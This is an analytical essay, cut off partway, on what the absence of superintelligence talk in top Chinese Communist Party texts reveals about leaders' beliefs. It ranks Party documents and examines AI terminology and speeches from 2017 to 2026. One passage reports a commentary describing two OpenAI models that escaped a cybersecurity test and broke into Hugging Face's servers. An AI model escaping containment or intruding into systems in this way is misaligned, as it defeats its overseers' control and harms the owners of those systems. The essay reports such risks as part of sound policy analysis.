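# What the absence of superintelligence talk in top Chinese Communist Party texts shows about leaders' beliefs

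## The question, the texts and the terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all kinds of intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. Technology executives in the United States and China talk about both, and American politicians now use the terms too. The Chinese Communist Party sets out its position on AI in congress reports, five-year plans, news summaries of leaders' meetings and the published speeches of its general secretary, Xi Jinping. Those texts almost never mention superintelligence, and they give no date for AGI. Xi and his colleagues might not expect either technology. They might also expect both and have reasons not to say so, or the Party's way of writing might lead it to omit the subject whatever its leaders think.

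Some Chinese company heads have spoken about AGI or superintelligence. In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, collected statements in which Liang Wenfeng of the AI company DeepSeek named AGI as the firm's goal and Tang Jie, founder of the rival lab Zhipu, spoke of research on superintelligence. In the United States, President Trump ordered federal agencies on September 29, 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to define the new term, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The order renames an existing technology and makes no forecast, so it is weak evidence that American leaders expect superintelligence in the strict sense.

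Trump's officials had already used the term "superintelligence" when presenting the results of a meeting with Xi, and on September 26 a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about it. The spokesperson replied that China respects the American *tifa* (提法). A *tifa* is a fixed official wording that lower officials have to repeat. The spokesperson still called the technology itself 人工智能, "artificial intelligence". Zhao (2026) reported the exchange for Chinese state television in *美方用“超级智能”代替“人工智能”，外交部回应*.

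### How much each kind of text counts

Party leaders debate in restricted internal channels and publish the positions they settle on. In *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a guide from the American think tank RAND, Wang (2025) ranks documents that the leadership approves collectively as the most authoritative. Roughly, a text ranks higher when more of the senior leadership had to agree to it and more people below them have to act on it.

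| Text | Who speaks | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Party congress reports, plenum documents, five-year plans | The Central Committee as a body (for five-year plans, the state adopts a text built on the Committee's proposals) | The whole Party and state |
| Xi's published speeches | Xi, as general secretary | Officials at every level, whose own documents must agree with them |
| Politburo readouts (official news summaries of closed meetings) | The state news agency, for the Politburo | Ministries and provinces, which take their priorities from them |
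| State Council plans | The cabinet, under the premier | Ministries and local governments |
| *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theory journal; *People's Daily* editorials | The journal or newspaper, as a Party organ | Nobody directly, though officials look there for the approved argument |
| Signed newspaper articles | The author | Nobody |

The Party has procedures for passing its highest-ranking texts down to lower officials, and a newspaper article triggers none of them. Officials show loyalty by repeating a leader's *tifa* word for word, a practice called *biaotai* (表态). Local committees hold regular study sessions on the centre's decisions, and Wang notes that under Xi the Party also checks lower-level regulations and policy papers against those decisions and Xi's speeches. Center for Strategic Translation's *The National Congress of the Communist Party of China* describes propagandists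 urging officials, for years after a congress, to study its themes and carry out its "spirit".

Snape's *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course* describes the congress report as arguably the most important Party document. It appears only once every five years. The latest dates from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next congress is due in the second half of 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer*. No congress report has therefore appeared since the current AI boom began, so the absence of superintelligence from the latest one is very weak evidence about what leaders believe now.

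On July 17, 2026, Xi addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai and made four points about governing AI. Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency, restated all four the same day. In November, Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay in *Qiushi* on the difficulties of governing AI globally, repeated them in identical words. The two pieces also share, almost character for character, a long passage on laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Only the *Qiushi* essay warns that AI might develop unexpected goals during an "intelligence explosion" (very fast progress that results when AI improves AI) and might even threaten human survival. The shared passages are good evidence of Xi's line, while the warning is better evidence of what the journal's editors thought they could print.

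People disagree about how much the warning counts, partly because *Qiushi* publishes several kinds of writing. In 2026 it ran *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026), a signed article by the head of a state research academy, and *让技术永远成为人的工具* (Wen, 2026), a commentary under a pen name. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, considers the language on existential risk in Qing Yuan's essay the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post acknowledges that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

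Less authoritative texts discuss superintelligence openly. In January 2026 *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a dialogue between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about why the world was paying attention to "super AI". The state-run *China Daily* followed in February with an English version, *Superintelligence development* (Zeng and Peng, 2026). Wang would class such a piece as semi-authoritative at most, since it conveys an influential person's view and lacks the marks of institutional backing. Still, its publication shows that the word's absence from the higher texts cannot be due to a blanket ban on it.

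Counting words is a poor way to interpret these documents. Many foreign analysts noted that the 2022 congress report uses "security" 91 times, up from 54 in 2017, and concluded that security had become more important relative to other priorities. Wang objects that a phrase's importance depends on its place in Party doctrine and how widely officials adopt it, not on how often it appears in one document. A count of zero needs at least as much care, because the subject may appear under another name.

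### What the Chinese terms mean

Chinese terms for AI follow a progression that writers on AI often describe, from narrow systems through general ones to superintelligence. Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, calls this the common view but disputes it, arguing in *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (Yang, 2025) that the progression is not continuous. The term 强人工智能, "strong AI", contrasts with "weak" AI, which does one kind of job. Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, used the pair in *People's Daily* in February 2025 to describe a transition from weak to strong. Superintelligence has two terms, 超级智能 and 超级人工智能, and *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* (Yang, 2026) lists both as keywords.

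The difficult term is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), the usual translation of AGI. The first two characters can mean "general", like a mind that can turn to anything, or "general-purpose", like a tool with many uses. They have the second meaning in 通用目的技术, the economists' term "general-purpose technology". In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an article in the Party journal *Red Flag Manuscript*, Yang Jianlei (2026) called AI a general-purpose technology while insisting that it is a tool of production with no independent consciousness.

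The meaning of 通用人工智能 matters because a Politburo meeting in spring 2023 called for its development, the first time the top leaders had used the term. ChinaTalk presented the argument over this as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Skeptic's best evidence is a *People's Daily* op-ed from a couple of months later, which referred to the meeting and contrasted the term with "specialized AI". The op-ed took the term to mean systems that can do several tasks, and said they were still at an early stage. The industry ministry then listed the term in a funding round beside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces.

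William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at Georgetown University, think the ambiguity is a myth. In an interview with Kuo for *The Diplomat*, they say the computer scientist Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term as a name for the same concept as AGI. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds that they use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese term.

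Hannas and Chang have the better evidence on how Chinese writers generally use the phrase, but the op-ed bears more directly on what the Politburo meant in 2023, because part of that newspaper's job is to explain the leadership's new phrases. Still, an op-ed has far less authority than the meeting it explains. This one also leaves room for the stronger meaning, since an early-stage system that can do several tasks might be an immature form of AGI. When 通用人工智能 appears in a top text, it could therefore mean anything from a versatile chatbot to a machine with human abilities, and readers have to judge which from the rest of the passage.

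Other terms can also mislead. Since September 2026, 超级智能 has also been the Chinese translation of Trump's new label for ordinary AI, so a search for it will now find articles about American administrative documents. Many read Qing Yuan's 智能爆发 as "intelligence explosion", but some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst". The term "AGI" can be misleading too. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* examined a Chinese community site named "Way to AGI" and found hundreds of documents on chatbots, contests and making money, of which two discussed AGI as a concept.

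### Four beliefs inside one

Qian advises anyone who wonders how seriously China takes AGI to ask first what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. Meaning is a problem for the believing as well as for the term. ChinaTalk uses the slang "AGI-pilled" for people who think that AI surpassing humans at essentially all relevant mental work is possible *and* likely to arrive within years, a conviction that then justifies very large investments. At least four separate beliefs tend to travel together under such labels:

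- AI of this kind is possible.
- It is near, meaning years away and not decades.
- Whoever builds it first will gain lasting power over everyone else.
- It could escape human control.

The second belief requires the first. Otherwise, a person can easily hold one of these beliefs without another, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. When ChinaTalk concluded in early 2025 that there was no clear sign of senior policymakers believing in short AGI timelines, that finding concerned nearness and left open whether the same people thought AGI possible in principle. The newsletter's Believer errs in the opposite direction, arguing that caution doesn't equal disbelief because nobody would fear extinction from a technology they thought could never be transformative. That is a fair argument, but it shows only a belief that such technology is possible, since a leader might take precautions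 against something he considers unlikely.

Suppose a vice premier believed exactly what Qing Yuan wrote in *Qiushi*. He would think that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that AI could one day threaten human survival, but he would have no date in mind, because the essay gives none. The essay treats the danger as common to all countries and calls for cooperation, so he would not think that the first country to build such a system wins permanently. He would hold the fourth belief and some version of the first. He would fund safety testing and international talks but see no reason for a crash programme. The essay contains neither 通用人工智能 nor 超级智能, and his speeches might not either.

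Someone can believe that machines could match human abilities (AGI) without believing that they could far exceed them (superintelligence). The LessWrong post reports an impression that Chinese AI companies are coming to expect AGI but not superintelligence. If some leaders think the same, they could be seriously interested in AGI and silent about superintelligence without concealing anything.

### Whose beliefs count

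The Party has about 100 million members, but few have any say over national AI policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Central Committee has 205 members, of whom 23 sit on the Politburo and seven on its Standing Committee, China's top decision-making body. Xi heads all three. USCC's *CCP Decision Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022), a chapter from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes how Xi has centralized control of foreign policy and the armed forces and widened his discretion over the use of force. A decision to race for superintelligence, or to negotiate limits on it, would involve both fields, so Xi's beliefs matter more than anyone else's. Ding Xuexiang's matter second most. He is a vice premier and a member of the Standing Committee, and ChinaTalk identified him as the leader of the Party's Central Science and Technology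 Commission.

These leaders may have no shared view, or some of them may have no settled view at all. ChinaTalk objects that asking whether "China" is racing to AGI treats the country as a single actor, when company founders want AGI and officials want practical gains. Articles in Party journals also differ. In June 2026 Yang Jianlei described AI as a tool without a mind of its own, and five months later Qing Yuan described models that slip their constraints. An older disagreement concerns whether the top leaders govern collectively. Miller, in *The 18th Central Committee Leadership with Comrade Xi Jinping as General Secretary*, argued that Xi was not a strongman, citing Chinese media that consistently showed the Politburo working as a collective leadership, as it had under his predecessor. Official media are weak evidence on that point, and the USCC's later account contradicts Miller's.

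A dispute unrelated to AI gives a better reason to doubt that top leaders share a single view. In 2014 Xi began pressing the Party to give national security the same priority as economic development, which had been its declared first priority since 2002. The plenum communiqué of 2015 and the five-year plan after it kept development first. The leadership did not adopt a fixed phrase for Xi's position until 2020, and uses of it in Chinese newspapers rose from 40 in 2019 to 1,594 in 2021. Wang infers that other leaders had quietly resisted for six years. He cautions that an analyst reading Party documents in 2014 could not have known with any confidence that Xi was failing to get his way, because the lack of a response became noticeable only after the leadership responded.

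## What the top texts say and leave out, 2017 to 2026

The ambiguous term for general AI, 通用人工智能, appears in a 2017 State Council plan, a 2023 Politburo readout and the 2026 five-year plan, each time in a phrase or a single clause. Loss of control (失控), the official phrase for AI escaping human direction, did not appear in Xi's speeches until 2026. The table lists the main texts in order. Their published versions contain neither of the two Chinese words for superintelligence and give no date for AGI. "None reported" means that analysts who have described a text mention no such wording.

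| Date | Text | Key wording | General AI (通用人工智能)? | Loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council, New Generation AI Development Plan | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, "data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI" | Once, as a research topic | No |
| April 28, 2023 | Politburo readout | 重视通用人工智能发展, "attach importance to developing general AI" | Yes | No, only "risks" |
| April 25, 2025 | Politburo study session readout | 自主可控, "autonomously controllable" | No | No |
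| August 2025 | State Council, AI Plus opinions | 人工智能+, "AI Plus" | No | No |
| January 2026 | Xi to ministers | "epoch-making technological transformation" | None reported | None reported |
| January 2026 | Xi to a Politburo study session on future industries | A warning about future technologies | None reported | Yes, but not about AI in particular |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan outline | Exploring "development pathways toward" 通用人工智能 | Once | None reported |
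| March 2026 | Government work report | AI Plus and open-source models | No | None reported |
| July 17, 2026 | Xi at the World AI Conference | 当机器开始思考, "when machines begin to think" | No | Yes |
| November 16, 2026 | *Qiushi* essay signed 青原 | 智能爆发, "intelligence explosion" or "burst" | No | The idea, without the word |

### From a research topic to a Politburo sentence

The 2017 plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It uses the term 通用人工智能 (general AI) once, in a box of basic research topics, at the end of a list of work on "big data intelligence". That item concerns mathematical models and falls far short of a decision to build general AI, for which the plan sets no milestone.

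*China's Advanced AI Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), puts less weight on the phrase and more on the research. It follows three fields named in the plan (conventional AI, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces) through some 30 organizations, and concludes that China views this research as moving toward general AI. This is useful evidence about the organizations but weaker evidence about the cabinet that approved the list, since scientists can have larger ambitions than the officials who set their topics.

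The Politburo took up the term "general AI" on April 28, 2023, at a meeting on the economy five months after the release of ChatGPT. In the one relevant sentence of the readout, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to general AI, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. The readout does not define the term, which is why the *People's Daily* op-ed that followed matters so much.

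That op-ed was the Skeptic's best evidence in ChinaTalk's debate, but it also equated general AI with 强人工智能, "strong AI", meaning AI that reasons as people do. Someone thinking only of multi-purpose software would have had little reason to mention strong AI, which makes it likelier that the author saw systems able to do several tasks as an early stage toward AGI. If so, the Politburo endorsed something fairly close to AGI in 2023. But strong AI in this sense only matches human reasoning, so the op-ed doesn't support the idea that leaders were thinking about superintelligence.

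### Applications, with deadlines

Two years later the Politburo devoted a whole study session to AI. At these closed meetings, members hear an outside expert and then Xi speaks. The Politburo holds one roughly every six weeks, and the only earlier session on AI was in October 2018. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture, and the members discussed it. The public record is Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), which reports Xi's remarks at length but nothing that Zheng or the other members said. If somebody brought up AGI, the readout would not necessarily show it.

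Xi's reported remarks are about winning superiority in AI, mastering high-end chips and basic software, and using AI in industry. He called for a strong orientation toward applications. He also spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and wanted systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, all three of which he listed again in Shanghai in 2026. The term 通用人工智能 does not appear. Its presence in one clause of the 2023 readout and its absence from this one are very weak evidence that the leadership had lost interest in the idea.

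The word 可控, "controllable", is ambiguous too. In the readout Xi wants AI hardware and software to be 自主可控, "autonomously controllable", which means free of dependence on foreign suppliers. A few paragraphs later he wants AI itself to be safe, reliable and controllable. A search of these documents for worries about runaway AI will therefore find 可控 everywhere, but the word often refers to reliance on American chips.

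In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on the AI Plus initiative, a programme to spread AI through the economy, public services and government. The State Council wants more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and it expects China to enter a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. The document lists opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic discrimination as risks, but does not mention AGI.

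A general reluctance to put dates on AI therefore cannot explain why the texts give no date for AGI. Chinese planners set dates for what they want lower officials to deliver. They can give provinces quotas for AI adoption, which provinces can measure and report, but they could not do the same for AGI.

### January to March 2026

Xi spoke about AI at least twice in January 2026. In a meeting with ministers, he called it an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it to the industrial revolution and the early internet, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI* (2026). He grouped it with quantum computing and biotechnology, and he warned provincial governments against reckless spending on it. TechRadar's account is second-hand, so the exact wording deserves little weight. As reported, Xi saw AI as a major change, and his instructions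 to the ministers were about bottlenecks and wasted money.

The other occasion was the Politburo's 24th study session, on future industries. *Qiushi* later printed an excerpt from Xi's speech as its lead article, as Manoj notes in *Deep dive into Qiushi's latest edition*. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, says that Xi warned about loss of control at the session while discussing future technologies in general. Her comment appears in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

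The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, came out in March and ranks above every text discussed so far. It encourages "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI", as translated by Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Costigan holds that "general" in the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, refers to the tool's uses, whereas American definitions emphasize human-like intelligence. In the same collection, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute translates the same passage as exploring "artificial general intelligence". The old argument about the term therefore remains unresolved in the highest-ranking text that contains it.

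The neighbouring items help a little in interpreting 通用人工智能 (general AI). According to Triolo, the planners *promote* multimodal models (which handle images and sound as well as text), agents and embodied intelligence, but only *explore* general AI. Multimodal models and agents were already on the market in March 2026. So was software with many uses, and if 通用人工智能 meant only that, there would have been no need to explore pathways toward it. The weaker verb suggests that the drafters had in mind something that did not yet exist, but it doesn't show how capable they expected it to be.

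Costigan also infers from the word "pathways" that general AI is a longer-term goal, at least a few years off. It appears in the five-year plan but, on her reading, was not pressing enough for the one-year plan, the government work report that the premier delivered the same month, which does not mention AGI. Her inference is reasonable, but the two documents serve different purposes. A work report lists what ministries will do this year, so a government that expected AGI in 2029 might still have nothing to put in the 2026 report.

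None of this means the planners expected little from AI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, against six in its predecessor. The passage on AI Plus, which Yang Jianlei quotes at the start of his article in *Red Flag Manuscript*, lists among its aims 生产力革命性跃迁, a "revolutionary leap in productive forces". That is about as strong as Marxist economic language gets. It describes an enormous change in production, with people still directing it.

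### Xi in Shanghai

Xi's speech of July 17, 2026 is the best single source on how he talks about AI. His earlier substantial remarks came mostly from study sessions, which outsiders read about in summaries. For this speech, the government released a full text with an official English version, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026).

Near the start, Xi put AI in a line of major inventions. The steam engine brought industrial civilization, electricity "brightened up modern society", and the internet connected the world. Each produced a leap in economic and social development, and by implication AI will produce the next. This makes AI seem very important but also rather normal. The comparison is little evidence of whether Xi expects AGI, because people who do expect it also compare AI to the industrial revolution.

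He then asked four questions, the first of which was "How to get along with thinking machines?" in the official English. *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a bilingual version from the newsletter Sinocism, gives the Chinese as 当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处, or "when machines begin to think, how are humans to get along with them?" The Chinese suggests that machines are just starting to think, or are about to, while the official English implies that they already do. Xi's other questions concerned algorithms that take part in decisions, technology that challenges ethics and a widening divide between countries, all of which exist already. He most likely meant the chatbots and agents of 2026 and their near successors.

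Official writers have since linked Xi's questions to quite different worries. A week after the speech, the overseas edition of *People's Daily* ran a series on them, and Wang Meihua's *如果AI代替我们来思考* (2026) took up the question about ethics by discussing students who hand their thinking over to AI. In *Qiushi* in November, Qing Yuan used the phrase about machines beginning to think to introduce a contrast between Western individual rights and developing countries' right to fair development. A phrase with such varied uses is poor evidence that Xi expects AGI, though he did choose it over blander ones.

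The parts on safety are more specific. Xi wanted AI to be "always under human control", and near the end he said we must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati identifies this as Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. The idea had already appeared at lower levels. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), a 2024 Chinese safety framework dealt with autonomous behaviour that could rival human control, and a 2025 revision developed the point.

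It is less clear what Xi meant by losing control. He distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险), roughly those that arise inside an AI system and those that follow from its use. Arcesati takes this as a sign that he may be worried about flaws in the models themselves. But she doubts that China's leaders share foreign safety researchers' preoccupation with alignment (whether an AI's goals match what people want). One of her reasons is an essay that *Qiushi* ran the day before the speech, in which human control had the broader meaning of preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI.

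When Xi said in the speech that people must shape AI's values with "humanity's common values" (全人类共同价值), he was probably talking about whose culture a model reflects, not about alignment, although the line sounds like it. The phrase is a Party *tifa* (official formulation) that Beijing sets against the "universal values" of the West, and Xi used it under the heading of respect for different civilizations.

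Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed how much space safety received. Leaders used to leave it to the end or give it a perfunctory mention, but Xi had also discussed it at length at a national science conference a few days before Shanghai. Lu's explanation does not require leaders to have become more afraid of AI. Officials could treat the dangers of frontier models as remote while Chinese models lagged. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, a country that wants to lead on global governance gains from showing that it shares foreigners' concerns. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

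The speech doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, or forecast what AI will be able to do in any given year. Xi did give numbers and a deadline for other things, saying that over the next five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and bring its AI weather-warning system to 30 countries.

### A breakout and a minister's list

A week after the speech, *Qiushi*'s website (not the journal itself) published a commentary by Zhong Yan (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"). It described how two OpenAI models had broken out of a cybersecurity test that month. The models exploited a flaw to reach the internet, inferred that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong then addressed whether there is a risk of AI getting out of control, a question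 the higher texts avoid, and wrote that many specialists think there is and that a growing body of opinion regards the risk as real and no longer science fiction.

The commentary has nearly everything that the top texts lack, including 通用人工智能 in the strong sense, a probability and a date. All three come from foreigners. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, puts the odds that AI escapes control completely at 10% to 20%. Elon Musk forecasts that AI may surpass human intelligence across the board by 2030 and warns that people may not be able to control AGI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, appears as the sceptic. Zhong endorses none of the figures. Zhong is also plainly criticising the United States, presenting the breakout as proof that lax American regulation could let AI get out of control. Even so, readers of the Party's theory website could learn in July 2026 that serious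 people think AI may overtake humans within four years.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI's dangers on September 13, at the end of a week in which American AI companies had warned about human extinction and Beijing had dismissed such talk as "fearmongering". *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that Chen listed six principal risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. Deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" that could damage social stability came first, followed by cyber threats. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) observes that Chen did not mention human extinction. Although a security minister has professional reasons to put the regime first, the omission is notable because a senior official was describing his worries about AI while extinction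 was in the news.

### The *Qiushi* essay of November 16

Nine weeks later it appeared in an essay by Qing Yuan (青原), published in *Qiushi*'s issue 22 of 2026 under the column heading "Focus on AI". The byline gives no post or institution. Party publications often use pen names for work by their own staff or by writing groups, and this is probably one, but it is unclear whether it covers one person or several. The anonymity affects how much the essay can show, because responsibility for a pen-named essay stays with the journal, whereas readers could take a minister's signed article as his ministry's position.

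The warning is a single three-part sentence in an essay of several thousand characters. It comes near the end of a paragraph on dangers that cross borders, after forged recordings of politicians, AI-driven attacks on water and power systems, and weapons that leave less time for decisions. Qing Yuan introduces it as "more alarming" than these.

- 前沿模型已有脱离人类约束的迹象: "frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints". This is a plain assertion about the present. Qing Yuan gives no example, though the OpenAI breakout would be an obvious one.
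- 人工智能在智能爆发的过程中有可能发展出与人类预期不一致的目标: in the course of an intelligence explosion, AI "may develop goals inconsistent with human expectations". The word 有可能, "may", applies to the goals. Nothing in the grammar makes the explosion itself doubtful.
- 甚至可能出现威胁人类生存的重大安全风险: "major safety risks that threaten human survival may even appear". Here the hedging is heaviest. What may appear is a *risk* to survival, which is weaker than a prediction of catastrophe.

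Readers disagree over whether 智能爆发 means "intelligence explosion" or "intelligence burst". 爆发 is the ordinary Chinese word for an eruption, an outbreak or a boom, while 爆炸 is the blunter word for an explosion, such as a bomb going off. Yang Jianlei's June article uses 爆发 for the rise of deep learning, where it clearly means a boom. Readers who prefer "intelligence burst" can therefore take Qing Yuan to mean the current rush of progress. On that reading, the essay contains no theory of self-improving machines.

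The rest of the essay supports the translation "explosion". Qing Yuan calls AI a technology capable of iterating on itself (自主迭代) and writes that advanced agents already show signs of continuous "self-evolution" (自我进化), so older methods of assessment cannot predict the limits of what they can do. The essay also follows the usual order of the intelligence-explosion argument, from self-improvement to goals that drift away from human ones to danger to survival. The translation dispute affects only whether the passage suggests sudden speed, since the looser translation keeps the warnings about goals and survival.

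Qing Yuan also departs from Xi's comparison with steam and electricity, describing AI as unlike any existing technology because it iterates so fast by itself and its prospects are highly uncertain. Someone who believes this has an honest reason not to publish a timetable.

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan judged that no outlet of such authority had printed stronger language on existential risk than the essay. His view carries weight because he has followed the subject for years. Sheehan (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had found that AI safety was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. His judgment of the essay compares it with earlier Party publications and does not establish whether the Politburo agrees with Qing Yuan.

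The essay's recommendations are mild next to its warning. Qing Yuan wants innovation and risk control to advance together, with reasonable room for industry to experiment, and does not ask anyone to slow down or pause. Qing Yuan also calls for safety "red lines" that nobody may cross, but does not say where they would be, and argues that international cooperation should begin with the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. None of the proposals deals specifically with an AI that develops its own goals. Qing Yuan uses the threat to survival as one more reason why no country can manage AI alone, and so as a reason to support the United Nations and the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

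An editor may also have included the sentence to prepare for talks between Xi and Trump. The two met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the issue came out, and on November 20 Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The talks would explain the timing, but the sentence could still be sincere. China's own record of the meeting is too short to settle the question.

### What is still missing, and at what rank

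The record is easier to judge by rank than by date. For each idea, this table gives the most authoritative text that contains it.

| Idea | Highest-ranking text that contains it |
|---|---|
| General AI (通用人工智能), in one sense or the other | 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 |
| Loss of control of AI | Xi's speech, July 2026 |
| An intelligence explosion, diverging goals, a threat to human survival | *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 |
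| Superintelligence by name, as a future technology | *People's Daily* dialogue, January 2026 |
| A date for AI surpassing people | Commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, July 2026, quoting Musk |
| A call to slow frontier AI | None of these texts |

The newspapers readily use the vocabulary. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), published in the military's *PLA Daily*, has the English abbreviation in its Chinese headline. Peng and Zeng begin the *People's Daily* dialogue by contrasting people's enthusiasm for 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence) with their talk of 超级人工智能 (artificial superintelligence), so at least one of the Party's commentators distinguishes between the two.

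Texts that rank above the newspapers do not mention superintelligence, and the foreign ministry's spokesperson kept saying 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) even when a journalist asked about the American term. As of early December 2026, the five-year plan, the work report, the Politburo readouts and Xi's published speeches contain no name for AI that far exceeds human ability, no date for AI that equals it, and no suggestion that AI might acquire goals of its own or endanger human survival. Xi and the planners want superiority in AI, but these texts do not tie it to reaching AGI first. They also do not call superintelligence impossible, distant or a foreign fantasy.

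## The case that the silence reflects what leaders believe

The simplest explanation for the silence is that Party leaders write about the AI they expect, a technology that will change factories, hospitals and government offices over the next decade. They set targets for those changes and leave out superintelligence because it plays no part in their plans. The targets support this reading, since a cabinet that expected machines to far exceed the best human minds by 2030 would have little reason to set smart-device adoption targets for that year.

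Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, published the fullest version of the case in February 2026, in *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026). He starts by comparing AI with other technologies. Chinese and American policymakers hold similar views of what is at stake in quantum computing, fusion and space, even where their methods differ. Both also think AI is enormously important, but only Washington seems to care about a race to AGI. The comparison counts against the idea that Chinese officials avoid all speculative technology, since nobody has built a working fusion power plant yet.

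The leaders must also be aware of the idea. In a presentation in autumn 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the industry now regards AGI as a certainty and that AI would go on to surpass human intelligence and improve itself. He called the result 超级人工智能, superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, who calls AGI his company's destination, met Xi and Premier Li Qiang in early 2025. If leaders have heard the case for AGI from the people trying to build it and still plan for something else, perhaps that case did not persuade them.

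### Why leaders might not expect it, or not mind coming second

Chan offers three explanations, beginning with doubt about the technical path. Many American technology leaders believe in "scaling laws", which Chan uses to mean that adding computing power to today's language models will lead to AGI. He finds more uncertainty in China about both the method and the pace. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, predicted in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Chinese company heads who talk about AGI don't give dates like that. The closest Chan found was a senior DeepSeek researcher's warning in 2025 that AI could take over human work in the next 10 to 20 years, and he calls even that rare.

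Engineers' views matter here only if they reach the leadership, most likely through policy advisers. In a 2025 article in The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk, and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers do not think AGI is imminent and see current methods as a promising step that will probably fall short of it. The article names no advisers, so readers can't check how close they are to Xi.

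Some of the doubters are eminent, though. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (Transformer, spring 2026) names Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Both argue that true AGI needs a body and has to interact with the physical world. A leader who took their advice would think the American forecasts assume the wrong method.

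Chan's next explanation is that people in China seem to think the country could catch up quickly, and even overtake, if another country reached AGI first. American officials, by contrast, often worry that the first country to reach AGI will have an advantage nobody can overcome. Chan takes his examples from a summit on AGI at Tsinghua University in early 2026. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent had hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, said that Chinese teams can rapidly copy a technical path once somebody has shown that it works, and cited electric vehicles. Another speaker, Yang Qiang, cited the internet, which began in the United States before China took the lead in consumer applications.

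Finally, Chan thinks policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet. The AI Plus programme resembles "Internet Plus", a 2015 campaign to spread internet use through industry and public services. Chan writes that nobody "won" the internet, and that the question was who could make the most of it over the long run. Matt Sheehan told Transformer that the Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. He thinks AI Plus closely matches how the Party imagined AI six years earlier. If he is right, ChatGPT and everything after it had done little to change the leaders' basic picture of AI by the time they wrote the programme.

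### The secrecy objection

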